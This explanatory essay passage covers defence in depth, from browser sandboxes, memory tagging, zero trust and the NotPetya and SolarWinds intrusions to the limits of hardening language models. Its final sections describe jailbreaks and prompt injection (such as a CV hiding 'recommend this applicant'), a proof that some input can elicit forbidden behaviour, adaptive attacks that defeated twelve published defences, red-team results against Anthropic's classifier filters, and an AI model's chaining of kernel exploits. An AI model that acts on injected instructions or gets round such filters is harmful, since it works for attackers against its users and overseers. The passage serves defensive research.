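If c is 0.02 and each layer's total chance of failure stays the same as before, the result is about 0.023, most of which comes from the shared method. Removing the shared weakness would reduce the result to about 0.003, whereas adding a fourth layer that also falls to this method, and otherwise fails one year in ten, would reduce it only to about 0.020.

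The kernel is the most important shared weakness on a single machine. Chromium relies on the operating system to enforce its sandbox instead of building its own security model. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but a kernel flaw that a renderer can reach may defeat both the sandbox and the separation between sites. The processor is another shared weakness, as Spectre showed. Programs also share code. Firefox's source contains a copy of Chromium's sandbox library for Windows, so one mistake there could weaken both browsers.

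Failures can be correlated even when the layers have no code in common. An attacker who can escape a browser's sandbox is more likely than average to be able to exploit a kernel too. Better tools also help attackers at every layer. If they raised the three chances to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the chance of breaching all three layers, assuming independence, would rise from 0.005 to 0.225. That is a factor of 45, although no single layer's chance rose by more than a factor of five.

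Patching any one flaw in a chain breaks the chain until the attacker finds a replacement. If each flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, as in RAND's collection of exploits, and flaws became public independently at a constant rate, a chain of three would last 2.3 years on average. The attacker needs all the flaws to work at the same time, which is harder than finding each one at some point during the year.

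### Making a flaw unusable

Memory tagging leaves memory-safety errors in a program but stops attackers from using many of them. In the version developed by the chip designer Arm, the processor attaches one of 16 tags to every 16 bytes of memory. When a program reserves a block of memory, it receives the block's address together with the matching tag. On each access, the processor compares the tag supplied with the address to the tag on the memory, and it can stop the program if they differ.

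When the program releases the block, the system can give that memory a new tag. The old address no longer matches, so the processor can catch a use-after-free error. If the system picks the new tag at random from all 16, an attack has a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of passing one check and a 1 in 256 chance of passing two independent checks. The system can also give neighbouring blocks different tags, so a program that runs past the end of one block into the next always fails the check.

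The program still stops, so an attacker who only wants to crash it succeeds. Tagging also does nothing about logic errors, such as a privileged process that trusts the wrong sender. It is much weaker if the program restarts after each crash and nobody investigates, because an attacker with a 1/16 chance per attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding within 11 attempts. An attacker with another flaw that reveals the tags doesn't have to guess.

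### Defences that slow and defences that block

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 provide some evidence about how well layers of defense hold up against an AI model. Carlini and colleagues explain that a single flaw in a well-defended system often lets an attacker take only one forbidden action, such as reading the kernel's memory or changing it. In nearly a dozen cases, the model found and combined two, three or sometimes four flaws to take full control of Linux from an ordinary user's account. It also wrote a browser exploit that used four flaws to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. In another case, the researchers worked with the model to build a web page that gave an attacker write access to the kernel of any visitor's machine.

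The researchers also gave the model a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One exploit that needed more than one flaw took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

In a test without a sandbox, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The 181 figure is the one most often repeated, but it is less relevant to containment because it shows how much easier the first stage of an attack has become, not how often the model could get through the later stages.

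The model found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them that way. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered defences. In FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, the model did succeed, using a 17-year-old flaw to give a stranger full control of a file server. The usual protections did not cover that piece of code. One compiler check applied only to functions that stored text in a certain way, and FreeBSD did not randomise where its kernel sat in memory. The flaws also differed, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it shows why an owner should check that a defence covers the code in question.

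Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences which mainly make an attack tedious may become much weaker, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. They expect defences that impose a hard barrier to keep their value. For example, a defence that adds 200 hours of expert work at $100 an hour costs a human attacker $20,000, but it will deter few people if a model can do the same work for $500. A rule that bars a process from opening any files does not get weaker when labour gets cheaper, though the code that enforces it may have a flaw.

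The line between the two is less clear than this suggests. The researchers' examples of hard barriers include randomising the kernel's location in memory, but several of their own chains used another flaw to learn the location. In one case the kernel revealed an address by design. Randomisation is therefore a barrier only against attackers who can't learn the location. Their other example, a rule that a program cannot both write to a piece of memory and run it as code, doesn't depend on a secret, but attackers can sometimes get around it by reusing code already in memory.

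These results come from Anthropic, which made the model, and most of the details were still secret in April because the flaws had no patches. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports. Outsiders can use them later to check that the reports existed in April, but not that the exploits work.

### What containment costs

Site Isolation took far more work than the split in OpenSSH. Reis and colleagues report that the project took five years, and that about 350 contributors changed or added some 450,000 lines of code. Ordinary features had relied on one process holding the whole page. To search a page for a word, for example, Chrome must now collect results from several processes without revealing one site's contents to another. Chrome's total memory use rose by 9–13%, and pages took up to 2.25% longer to load.

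Compatibility also limited the protection. On up to 13.4% of page loads, the page changes its own address label to let different parts of one site work together. To avoid breaking these pages, Chrome isolates whole sites, so two services under the same domain name can still share a process. Chrome also lets through data files from other sites if it can't confirm their type, because many sites label their scripts wrongly. The extra memory use matters more on phones. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* says that Chrome isolated every site on desktop computers from version 67, but that on Android, version 77 by default isolated only sites where users log in. The browser process then needs extra checks, which Chromium calls "citadel" checks, to keep the remaining shared processes from accessing the isolated sites' data.

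All this machinery is software and has flaws of its own. One mistake in how Chrome handled temporary addresses let an attacker's page share a process with the site it was attacking. If the 450,000 lines had contained memory-safety flaws at the historical rate of Android's C and C++ code, there would have been about 450 of them. The number of flaws that matter is probably much smaller, since many of those lines replaced old ones or run inside a sandbox. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. The program is written in a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in one of its unsafe operations and let one customer's machine corrupt the host's memory. Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working exploit, although crashing the host would have been easy.

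A sandbox adds security if escaping from it takes another flaw that attackers don't already have. That is more likely when the broker accepts few kinds of request and the sandboxed code can reach little of the kernel. OpenSSH's monitor has about 900 lines of its own code and accepts only a short list of requests. A browser's broker has to support thousands of features, so it gives attackers many more places to look for flaws.

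No sandbox can protect data that the compromised part needs for its own work. A renderer restricted to a bank's website must hold the customer's account page, and if that page loads a malicious script from another company, the script runs in the same process. Similarly, a mail program must read the mail. Designers can divide such a program further, for instance by opening each attachment in its own sandbox, but some part will always need the data the attacker wants.

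## Limiting an attacker's spread through an organisation

An attacker who takes over a whole machine can use whatever that machine can reach on its network, which in many organisations is nearly everything. A firewall, which filters traffic, separates the internal network from the internet, and employees who work elsewhere connect through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel into the network. Machines inside the network largely trust one another. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compares this design to a castle with thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate, where anyone who gets through the gate can reach everything inside.

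Defending only a network's perimeter protects what is inside as long as no attacker gets in, but in a large organisation one probably will. If each of 1,000 laptops independently has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%.

### From one machine to many

An intrusion starts with a foothold, often one employee's computer. The attacker may exploit a flaw, trick someone into running a program, or log in with a stolen password. In the cases covered by Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), exploits were the most common way in, at 32%. Mandiant is a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins. *Nowhere, man* (2026), from Sophos, a British security company with mostly smaller clients, attributes only 16% of cases to exploited flaws and 67% to stolen or guessed passwords and other identity failures.

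The attacker then looks for credentials, meaning passwords and other proofs of identity. Operating systems keep some credentials in memory so that users don't have to type them repeatedly, and someone with full control of the machine may be able to copy them. If a technician has recently logged in to fix the computer, the technician's credentials may be there too, and may work on hundreds of other machines. The attacker logs in to one of these and searches again, a process called lateral movement. It may not require another software flaw, and each login can look like ordinary work.

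On Windows networks, attackers usually target Active Directory, the system that stores accounts and controls who may log in to what. Someone who controls it can create accounts and give them access to almost anything. Sophos found that attackers first tried to reach it a median of 3.4 hours after getting in.

Suppose each machine an attacker takes over gives access to R new machines on average. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first machine, is

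1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

Suppose an attacker starts with one machine, and each compromised machine leads to the compromise of R others on average. If R is below 1, the attack reaches an average of 1/(1 − R) machines in total, which is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the attack can spread until it runs out of machines. Containment therefore doesn't need to block every path to keep most intrusions small. But the average is misleading if a single stolen administrator password gives access to the whole network.

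### NotPetya and the recovery of Maersk

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya program spread quickly through organisations without a person directing each step. Attackers had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used it to send NotPetya to M.E.Doc's users. The American and British governments identified the attackers as Russian military intelligence. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the victims' files.

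NotPetya spread in two main ways. It used EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the NSA, against machines without Microsoft's patch. It also copied credentials from memory and used them to run itself on other machines through standard administration tools. A fully patched computer could therefore be infected because an unpatched one on the same network had an administrator's credentials in memory.

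The Danish shipping company Maersk was one of NotPetya's largest victims. The journalist Andy Greenberg, who interviewed its staff for Wired in 2018, reported that the company had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odessa, which was enough to let NotPetya in. Maersk's security staff had warned that the network lacked internal divisions. Managers approved and funded a plan to fix this but never carried it out, because their bonuses did not depend on it.

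Maersk had recent backups of most servers but no backups of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 machines that ran Active Directory. These copied their data to each other, so any one could restore the rest. The design protected against a broken disk or a fire in one office, but not against a program that destroyed every connected copy at once. One controller in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Employees carried its data to Britain and rebuilt the network from it. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

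Attackers now deliberately target an organisation's means of recovery. Mandiant describes ransomware groups that map an organisation's backups and delete them before making their demands. It recommends keeping copies of the identity system and the backup catalogue offline, or in storage where nobody can alter them, and rebuilding in an isolated environment. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that backup systems should not depend on the organisation's Active Directory, because an attacker who controls it could also delete the backups.

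Backups must also be clean. If an intruder has been present for two months, last week's backup may contain their tools, and restoring it would let them back in. An organisation therefore needs older backups, along with records that show when the intrusion began.

### Removing trust from the network

Zero trust is a network design that checks every request instead of trusting some because of where they come from. The idea is older than the name. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, notes that a group called the Jericho Forum argued in 2004 against relying on a single defence around a large network.

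*No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010), a report for the research firm Forrester, introduced the term "zero trust". The title refers to an old saying that a network should be like an M&M, hard on the outside and soft in the centre. Kindervag argued that security staff should stop dividing networks into trusted and untrusted parts, and should instead secure access to every resource regardless of location, give users only the access they need, and inspect and record all traffic.

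One of his examples was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings sold access to credit reports to criminals, who stole about 30,000 identities. The thefts continued for two years after he left the job in 2000, until a customer, Ford's credit company, noticed strange bills. A firewall was little use against someone with valid access codes. Cancelling the codes when he left would have stopped the later thefts. Zero trust would not necessarily have stopped the earlier ones, because his job required the codes and someone would have had to notice how he was using them.

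Google applied the idea on a large scale. According to the website *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, the company began its BeyondCorp project after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009. Ward and Beyer, who worked at Google, explain that the company moved its internal applications onto the internet, behind a gateway called an access proxy. Connecting to the network in a Google office gives a laptop few more privileges than connecting to one in a coffee shop.

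Only devices that Google manages can use the applications. Each has a certificate that identifies it in an inventory, which also records its condition. The certificate alone does not grant access. For example, a laptop without recent security updates may lose access to sensitive applications until it is updated. The user database is linked to personnel records, so it changes when someone moves to a new role or leaves. This would have helped in a case like Cummings's.

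Google could not move everyone to the new network at once without disrupting their work, so it installed a monitor on employees' machines that recorded the traffic the new network would block. An employee became a candidate for the move if the new network would have allowed more than 99.9% of their traffic over 30 days. The monitor could then block the remaining traffic as a trial, and after 30 successful days Google could move the device permanently. Employees who needed an application unsuited to the new network could get a temporary exemption.

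### One request, step by step

Rose and colleagues separate the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, from the policy enforcement point, which opens or blocks the connection. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out.

In one example, an employee uses a company laptop to open a personnel database. An agent, a program on the laptop, intercepts the request and sends it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. If the engine approves the request, the administrator gives the agent and a gateway in front of the database what they need to connect, such as an address and a temporary key. The agent and gateway then exchange encrypted data. The administrator can end the session later, for instance if the employee fails to log in again when asked.

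| Component | Job | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on the laptop (enforcement point) | Sends the request for a decision | Which requests need approval |
| Policy engine (decision point) | Allows or refuses access | The user's identity and permissions, the laptop's software and updates, the database's own rules, recent behaviour and reports of current attacks |
| Policy administrator (decision point) | Opens or ends the session | Whether the engine has approved it, and whether that approval still holds |
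| Gateway at the database (enforcement point) | Passes or blocks traffic | Whether the traffic belongs to an approved session |

Google's version combines some of these parts. When an engineer opens the code-review application, the access proxy requests the laptop's certificate and sends the engineer to a login page that requires a password and a second proof of identity. The proxy's access control engine then checks that the engineer belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level. It repeats these checks on every request and refuses access if any of them fails.

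A thief who has only the engineer's password fails this test because the thief's own computer has no certificate, but one who controls the engineer's laptop while the engineer is logged in may pass every part of it. Rose and colleagues write that zero trust prevents a compromised account from moving through the network, but concede that someone with a personnel employee's credentials and laptop may still be able to read the personnel database. Zero trust can limit the attacker to that employee's permissions. If the employee needs 20 of the organisation's 1,000 applications, the attacker starts with access to 2% of them instead of a route to all.

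The area behind the gateway is also trusted. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security check can walk freely among the boarding gates. This area is small when the gateway protects a single database, but older systems often have to share a gateway. An attacker who takes over one of them may then reach the others directly.

### Finding the intruder

Limits on access slow an attacker down, but someone still has to detect and end the intrusion. Organisations collect logs (records of logins, network connections and changes to machines) and search them for unusual patterns. An intruder can erase the logs on a machine they control, so Mandiant recommends sending them immediately to a central store. Firewall logs are often missing. In some of Sophos's cases, the firewalls kept them for seven days by default, and sometimes for only 24 hours.

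Employees also need practice responding to attacks. Microsoft has a full-time red team that uses real intruders' methods to attack its cloud services, and a blue team that defends them. The red team works on the live systems, without warning the engineers, but does not deliberately target customers' data. The blue team must gather evidence, work out how far the attack has spread, and remove the intruder as if the attack were real. Afterwards the two teams compare everything they did. Microsoft also runs automated attacks regularly to check that its alarms still work.

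Microsoft's 2014 paper on these exercises uses four measures of time. For the red team, they are the mean time to compromise a system and the mean time to gain higher privileges. For the blue team, they are the estimated times to detection and to recovery. The comparison between attack and defence is more useful than any of these times alone, because defenders prevent the damage only if

time to detect + time to remove < time the attacker needs.

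Better detection shortens the time defenders take to notice an attack, and containment lengthens the time attackers need to reach their goal. Sophos found that attackers who stole data typically began to do so about 79 hours after the attack started, and that victims noticed the attack less than two hours later. A defender who spotted the attempt on Active Directory after 3.4 hours would have had roughly three days to act before the theft began, although the two figures come from different sets of cases, so the difference between them may not apply to any one victim. Defenders also need to monitor their systems outside business hours, when attackers launched 88% of ransomware.

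Minor security alerts deserve attention because one criminal group often breaks in and then hands access to another. According to Kutscher, the median time to this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second's tools during the break-in. A security team that waits for signs of the second group is too late to prevent the handover.

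### How long intruders stay

Dwell time is the time between an intrusion and its detection. The latest figures from Mandiant and Sophos differ greatly:

| Cases | Typical dwell time |
|---|---|
| Mandiant, all investigations in 2025 | Median 14 days |
| Mandiant, espionage | Median 122 days |
| Mandiant, intrusions with the BRICKSTORM program | Average 393 days |
| Sophos, all cases, November 2024 to October 2025 | Median 3 days |
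| Sophos, organisations that called for help | Median 5 days |
| Sophos, critical cases among customers it already monitored | Median 2 days |

Both companies count only their own cases. Sophos selected 661 cases. Of these, 84% came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and 69% came from customers it was already monitoring. A year earlier, its median fell from four days to two because it added the monitored customers to the data, as SecurityBrief UK reported. The fall therefore does not show whether any given organisation became faster at detecting attacks.

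Mandiant's median time to discovery rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, which the company attributes partly to more cases of espionage and of North Koreans getting remote IT jobs under false identities. A change in the mix of cases can raise the median even if each kind is found as quickly as before. Suppose half of ordinary intrusions are discovered within 10 days and half of espionage cases within 122, with a constant daily chance of discovery in each group. If espionage grows from 8% to 16% of cases, the overall median rises from about 11 days to 12.6.

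Dwell time can also fall because attackers succeed sooner, for example by encrypting files after two days instead of ten. Attackers themselves informed the victim in 14% of Mandiant's cases, and in 44% of those involving ransomware. The share of victims who find the intruder themselves is a better measure of progress, and Mandiant reports that it rose from 43% to 52%. None of these figures include undetected intrusions, which may last the longest.

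Long intrusions also outlast the evidence, because many organisations delete logs after 90 days. If one of them discovers BRICKSTORM after a year, it cannot tell how the attackers got in or what they took. Mandiant warns that such a victim may have to assume the worst and tell customers so.

### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds intrusion shows that preventive measures can work as designed and still let an attacker in. SolarWinds, an American company, sells Orion, a program that monitors networks. Attackers whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the system that built Orion and inserted a hidden entrance, or backdoor, into the software. SolarWinds then signed the altered updates and distributed them from March 2020. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid, and customers who installed updates promptly were more exposed than those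 who did not.

Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed an update containing a backdoor. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had gone further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, roughly 0.6% of that number. The share was small mostly because the attackers were selective, rather than because defences were good. The backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks before contacting its operators, who then decided which victims were worth the risk of discovery.

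Containment helped some victims. The Orion backdoor needed to reach the internet to receive commands. CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in June 2021 that blocking outgoing connections from Orion servers would have neutralised it, and that some victims with this setting had suffered no further intrusion. An Orion server has little need to contact unknown addresses, so the block is an ordinary use of least privilege and requires no knowledge of the attack. CISA added that not every organisation could apply such a block.

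The security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant and was itself a victim, discovered the attack. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to receive an employee's login codes, and when they asked the employee, he or she knew nothing about it. The investigation led back to Orion, and FireEye published its findings on 13 December 2020, nearly nine months after the altered updates began. The US Justice Department had noticed suspicious traffic from an Orion server in May, as Zetter later reported in Wired, but the investigators it brought in did not recognise the wider attack. Detection limited the harm only after many victims had lost data, and it worked because FireEye's staff followed up a small anomaly that most organisations would have ignored.

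### The identity system as a single point of failure

At several victims of the SolarWinds attack, the attackers stole the key that a login server uses to sign tokens, which are digital records that a user has proved their identity. They could then forge a token for any user and read that user's email in Microsoft's cloud. Requiring a second proof of identity did not stop them, because the forged token showed that the user had already passed that check.

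Zero trust makes such a theft more serious, since every application relies on the same identity system. Suppose 20 applications each keep their own passwords, and attackers have an independent 2% chance each year of compromising each one. The chance that they compromise at least one is 33%, but the chance that they compromise all 20 is negligible. If all 20 rely on one identity system with the same 2% risk, there is a 2% chance each year that all of them are compromised together, and otherwise none are. The expected number of compromised applications is 0.4 a year in both cases.

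The central system is better on average only if its owner protects it better than 20 separate teams would protect their own systems. This is plausible, because the owner can concentrate money and skilled staff on one system. If the yearly risk falls to 0.2%, the expected loss falls tenfold. But the worst case is just as bad, and a central system is a more attractive target.

Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator who can change the policy engine's rules can grant access to any resource, by mistake or on purpose, and that a compromised policy administrator component can approve connections the rules forbid. An attacker who reads the list of permissions can also see which accounts are worth stealing. Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every change to these components. An outage is dangerous too, because nobody can work if the decision point is unreachable. Running copies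 in several places reduces that risk, but as Maersk found, copies that update each other can fail together.

Mandiant recommends managing the most critical systems, such as those that run an organisation's virtual machines, with separate accounts outside Active Directory. This gives up some of the convenience of central control to limit what an attacker can do with one stolen credential, the same trade-off as dividing a program into processes.

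### Adoption and measured benefit

The research firm Gartner surveyed 303 security leaders in late 2023 and found that 63% of their organisations had fully or partly implemented a zero-trust strategy, though for most of them it covered half of their systems or less. Google's *A new approach to enterprise security* states that most of the company's employees use BeyondCorp every day, but few firms have Google's engineering resources. Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* acknowledges that many organisations consider the approach too hard, slow or expensive, but maintains that the effort pays off. Forrester is not an independent source on this, because it has promoted zero trust for more than a decade.

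The largest public programme is in the US government. In January 2022, after SolarWinds, the White House budget office gave federal agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet a list of zero-trust goals. Employees had to use login methods that resist phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away credentials. Each agency had to list its devices, encrypt its internal traffic and make at least one internal application safely available over the internet without a VPN. In September 2024 the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, said the 24 largest agencies had completed more than 90% of the work.

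These figures measure completed tasks, not prevented damage. Three months after the deadline, the Treasury disclosed that Chinese state hackers had used a key stolen from BeyondTrust, a supplier of remote-support software, to reach employees' workstations. The breach shows that attackers could still get in through a trusted supplier, but it does not show that the programme failed, since the programme may have prevented other breaches or limited this one.

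Evidence on costs is also weak. A study for IBM in 2022 found that data breaches cost about $1 million less on average at organisations that used zero trust. Those organisations may also have had larger security teams or better backups, and IBM sells security services. A stronger test would compare similar organisations, or departments within one organisation, before and after they adopted zero trust, and measure how many systems each intruder reached. Red teams could measure this by starting from the same kind of foothold every year.

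### Whether detection takes money from prevention

Critics of "assume breach" worry that organisations will spend money on detecting attacks while neglecting to prevent them. Sophos, which sells products for both, concludes that "prevention still beats detection" in results as well as in time and effort. Its cases give some support for this, because many victims lacked basic precautions. In 59% of cases, the victim did not have multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Where Sophos could confirm which flaw was used, the attack came a median of 322 days after the maker issued a patch or warning.

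Prevention has gaps that more money won't close. Prompt patching would not have stopped the compromised SolarWinds update, and Kutscher estimates that attackers now begin to exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch is released. That average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few zero-days exploited long before their patches could skew it, so it is compatible with the many attacks Sophos reported on flaws that already had patches. An organisation therefore has to deal with attackers who use old, known flaws as well as those who use flaws nobody else knows about.

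Much of the spending also helps both to keep attackers out and to limit their spread. Multifactor authentication can block an attacker's first login and can stop one who is already inside from using a stolen password on the next machine. Removing unneeded permissions takes staff time but no new equipment. Round-the-clock monitoring is the main competitor for money. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, or at least 4.2 full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. More than half of the organisations in Sophos's data had 250 employees or fewer, and few firms of that size could justify such a team. They would do better to pay first for multifactor authentication, prompt updates and an offline backup that they have practised restoring, and then hire an outside company to watch their logs at night.

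## Whether weaknesses in AI models can be removed or must be assumed

When an ordinary program misbehaves, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and change them. OpenSSL's developers, for example, fixed Heartbleed by adding a missing length check. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The model writes an answer by using these weights to calculate repeatedly which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next. If it gives an answer its maker has forbidden, there is no single weight to correct.

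Makers instead train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want. This makes unwanted behaviour rarer but does not prove that no input will bring it back. Testing cannot prove this either, because there are too many possible inputs to try. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^500 different inputs of 100 tokens, compared with about 10^38 for Wheeler's program that adds two numbers. The seL4 researchers proved that their kernel meets an exact specification of what it should do, but nobody has written such a specification for a model that must help chemistry students while refusing to help poisoners.

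### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its maker has forbidden, such as explain how to make a weapon. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow instructions from someone other than its user or operator. The attacker doesn't need access to the model. For example, if a company uses a model to screen job applications, an applicant could hide the instruction "recommend this applicant" in their CV.

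David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning published by the NCSC in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model, however, receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence of tokens and processes both in the same way. Developers can mark the stranger's text and train the model to ignore instructions in it, but this only makes the model less likely to obey them.

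David C, a technical director at the NCSC, thinks that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that attackers can always trick into using its privileges for them. He advises designers to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

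### A proof that some input will work

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that training cannot make a model safe against every input. They treat the model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved component, P₊, and an ill-behaved one, P₋:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any input. Training can make α tiny, but a model adapts to its input, so each sentence more typical of the ill-behaved component raises that component's weight. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components are distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence adds, on average, at least β to the logarithm of the odds in favour of P₋. They also assume that P₋ behaves badly whatever the input. If every sentence is scored from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), the average score of P₋ never rises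 above some negative number γ.

Under these assumptions, they prove that some input brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε. The number of sentences it needs is

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

If the ill-behaved component starts with a weight α of one in 100 million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the input needs about 4.4 sentences. Further training that made the component a million times rarer would add only 2.8 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of α. Other precautions also lengthen the input but don't rule out the attack. If the operator has the model write 100 answers and picks the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about one more sentence in this example. If the operator starts every conversation with instructions to behave well, the required length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions.

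The theorem has an exception when training removes a behaviour completely, because α is then zero and the formula gives no finite length. Wolf and colleagues argue that current training methods weaken behaviours without removing them. They also suspect that such training raises β, which would make a behaviour easier to bring out on purpose even though it is rarer. In their tests, β was about five times as large for a model with this training as for one without it.

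Whether real models meet the assumptions is less certain. Nobody knows how to separate a model into two such components, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Meta's Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. The ordinary model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. But they tested only attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. A model might easily imitate a hostile speaker and still be unable to give correct instructions for something its training data barely covered. The proof also assumes that nothing alters the model's weights or internal calculations while it runs, and does not cover a separate filter that can block every answer.

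### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Many researchers have published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and most reported that almost no attacks succeeded. They had typically tested against a fixed list of known attacks, or with weak automated methods that weren't tailored to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. They got past all 12, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

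This is strong evidence against the published success rates, and it follows Kerckhoffs's rule that a designer should assume the enemy knows the system. It is weaker evidence about what an ordinary criminal could do, because Nasr and colleagues gave themselves ample computing power. They wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much an attacker would have to spend.

### Filters around the model

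The most thoroughly tested case for hardening comes from Anthropic, which trains its model to refuse and also puts a filter around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this filter, which uses two classifiers, models that here sort text into harmful and harmless. The researchers first wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model then wrote many examples of each kind, which the researchers varied by translating them, rephrasing them and imitating known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier on these examples to check what the user types, and another to check the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway if necessary.

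Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all such questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six.

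One reported attack had seemed to succeed completely, but it exploited an ordinary programming mistake that let the server send up to 128 more tokens after the filter signaled it to stop.

The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the requests people sent to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and colleagues then trained a version that needed less computation and had a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the model without the filter and fewer than 5% with it. The filter raised Claude's refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. Refusals were more common for chemistry questions than for other subjects.

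Willison objected to the test's focus on universal jailbreaks because a method that gets answers to only some of the questions would still expose a serious gap. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that making a weapon takes many steps and an attacker needs correct help with nearly all of them. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting such an answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. But an attacker could look up some missing steps elsewhere or rephrase a question, so the true chance may be much higher.

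A public trial in February 2025 was less favourable to the filter. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged throughout, although a company under real attack could have updated it.

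### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a redesigned filter that reads the question and the answer together. The old classifiers read them separately, so an attacker could split a forbidden exchange between them so that each half looked harmless. To save money, the system first runs a much simpler check, called a probe, on the numbers the model calculates internally as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of the traffic to the full classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block the answer.

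The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the usual detail.

| Filter | Computing cost (old filter = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter, question and answer read separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
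| The same, with a cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in security from the old filter to the final one is less certain because it is based on the discovery of a single vulnerability. If the final filter were no better than the old one, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but with a 12% chance of finding one or none.

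Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from the 2025 paper's 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the old filter as Cunningham and colleagues set it up for their own tests, and the two intermediate versions refused less often than the final one. Still, 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million requests, is low enough for a commercial product.

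Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing. Paid testers also did not find one for the version that first runs a classifier that uses little compute, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Whether testing finds a jailbreak therefore depends partly on who does the testing. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

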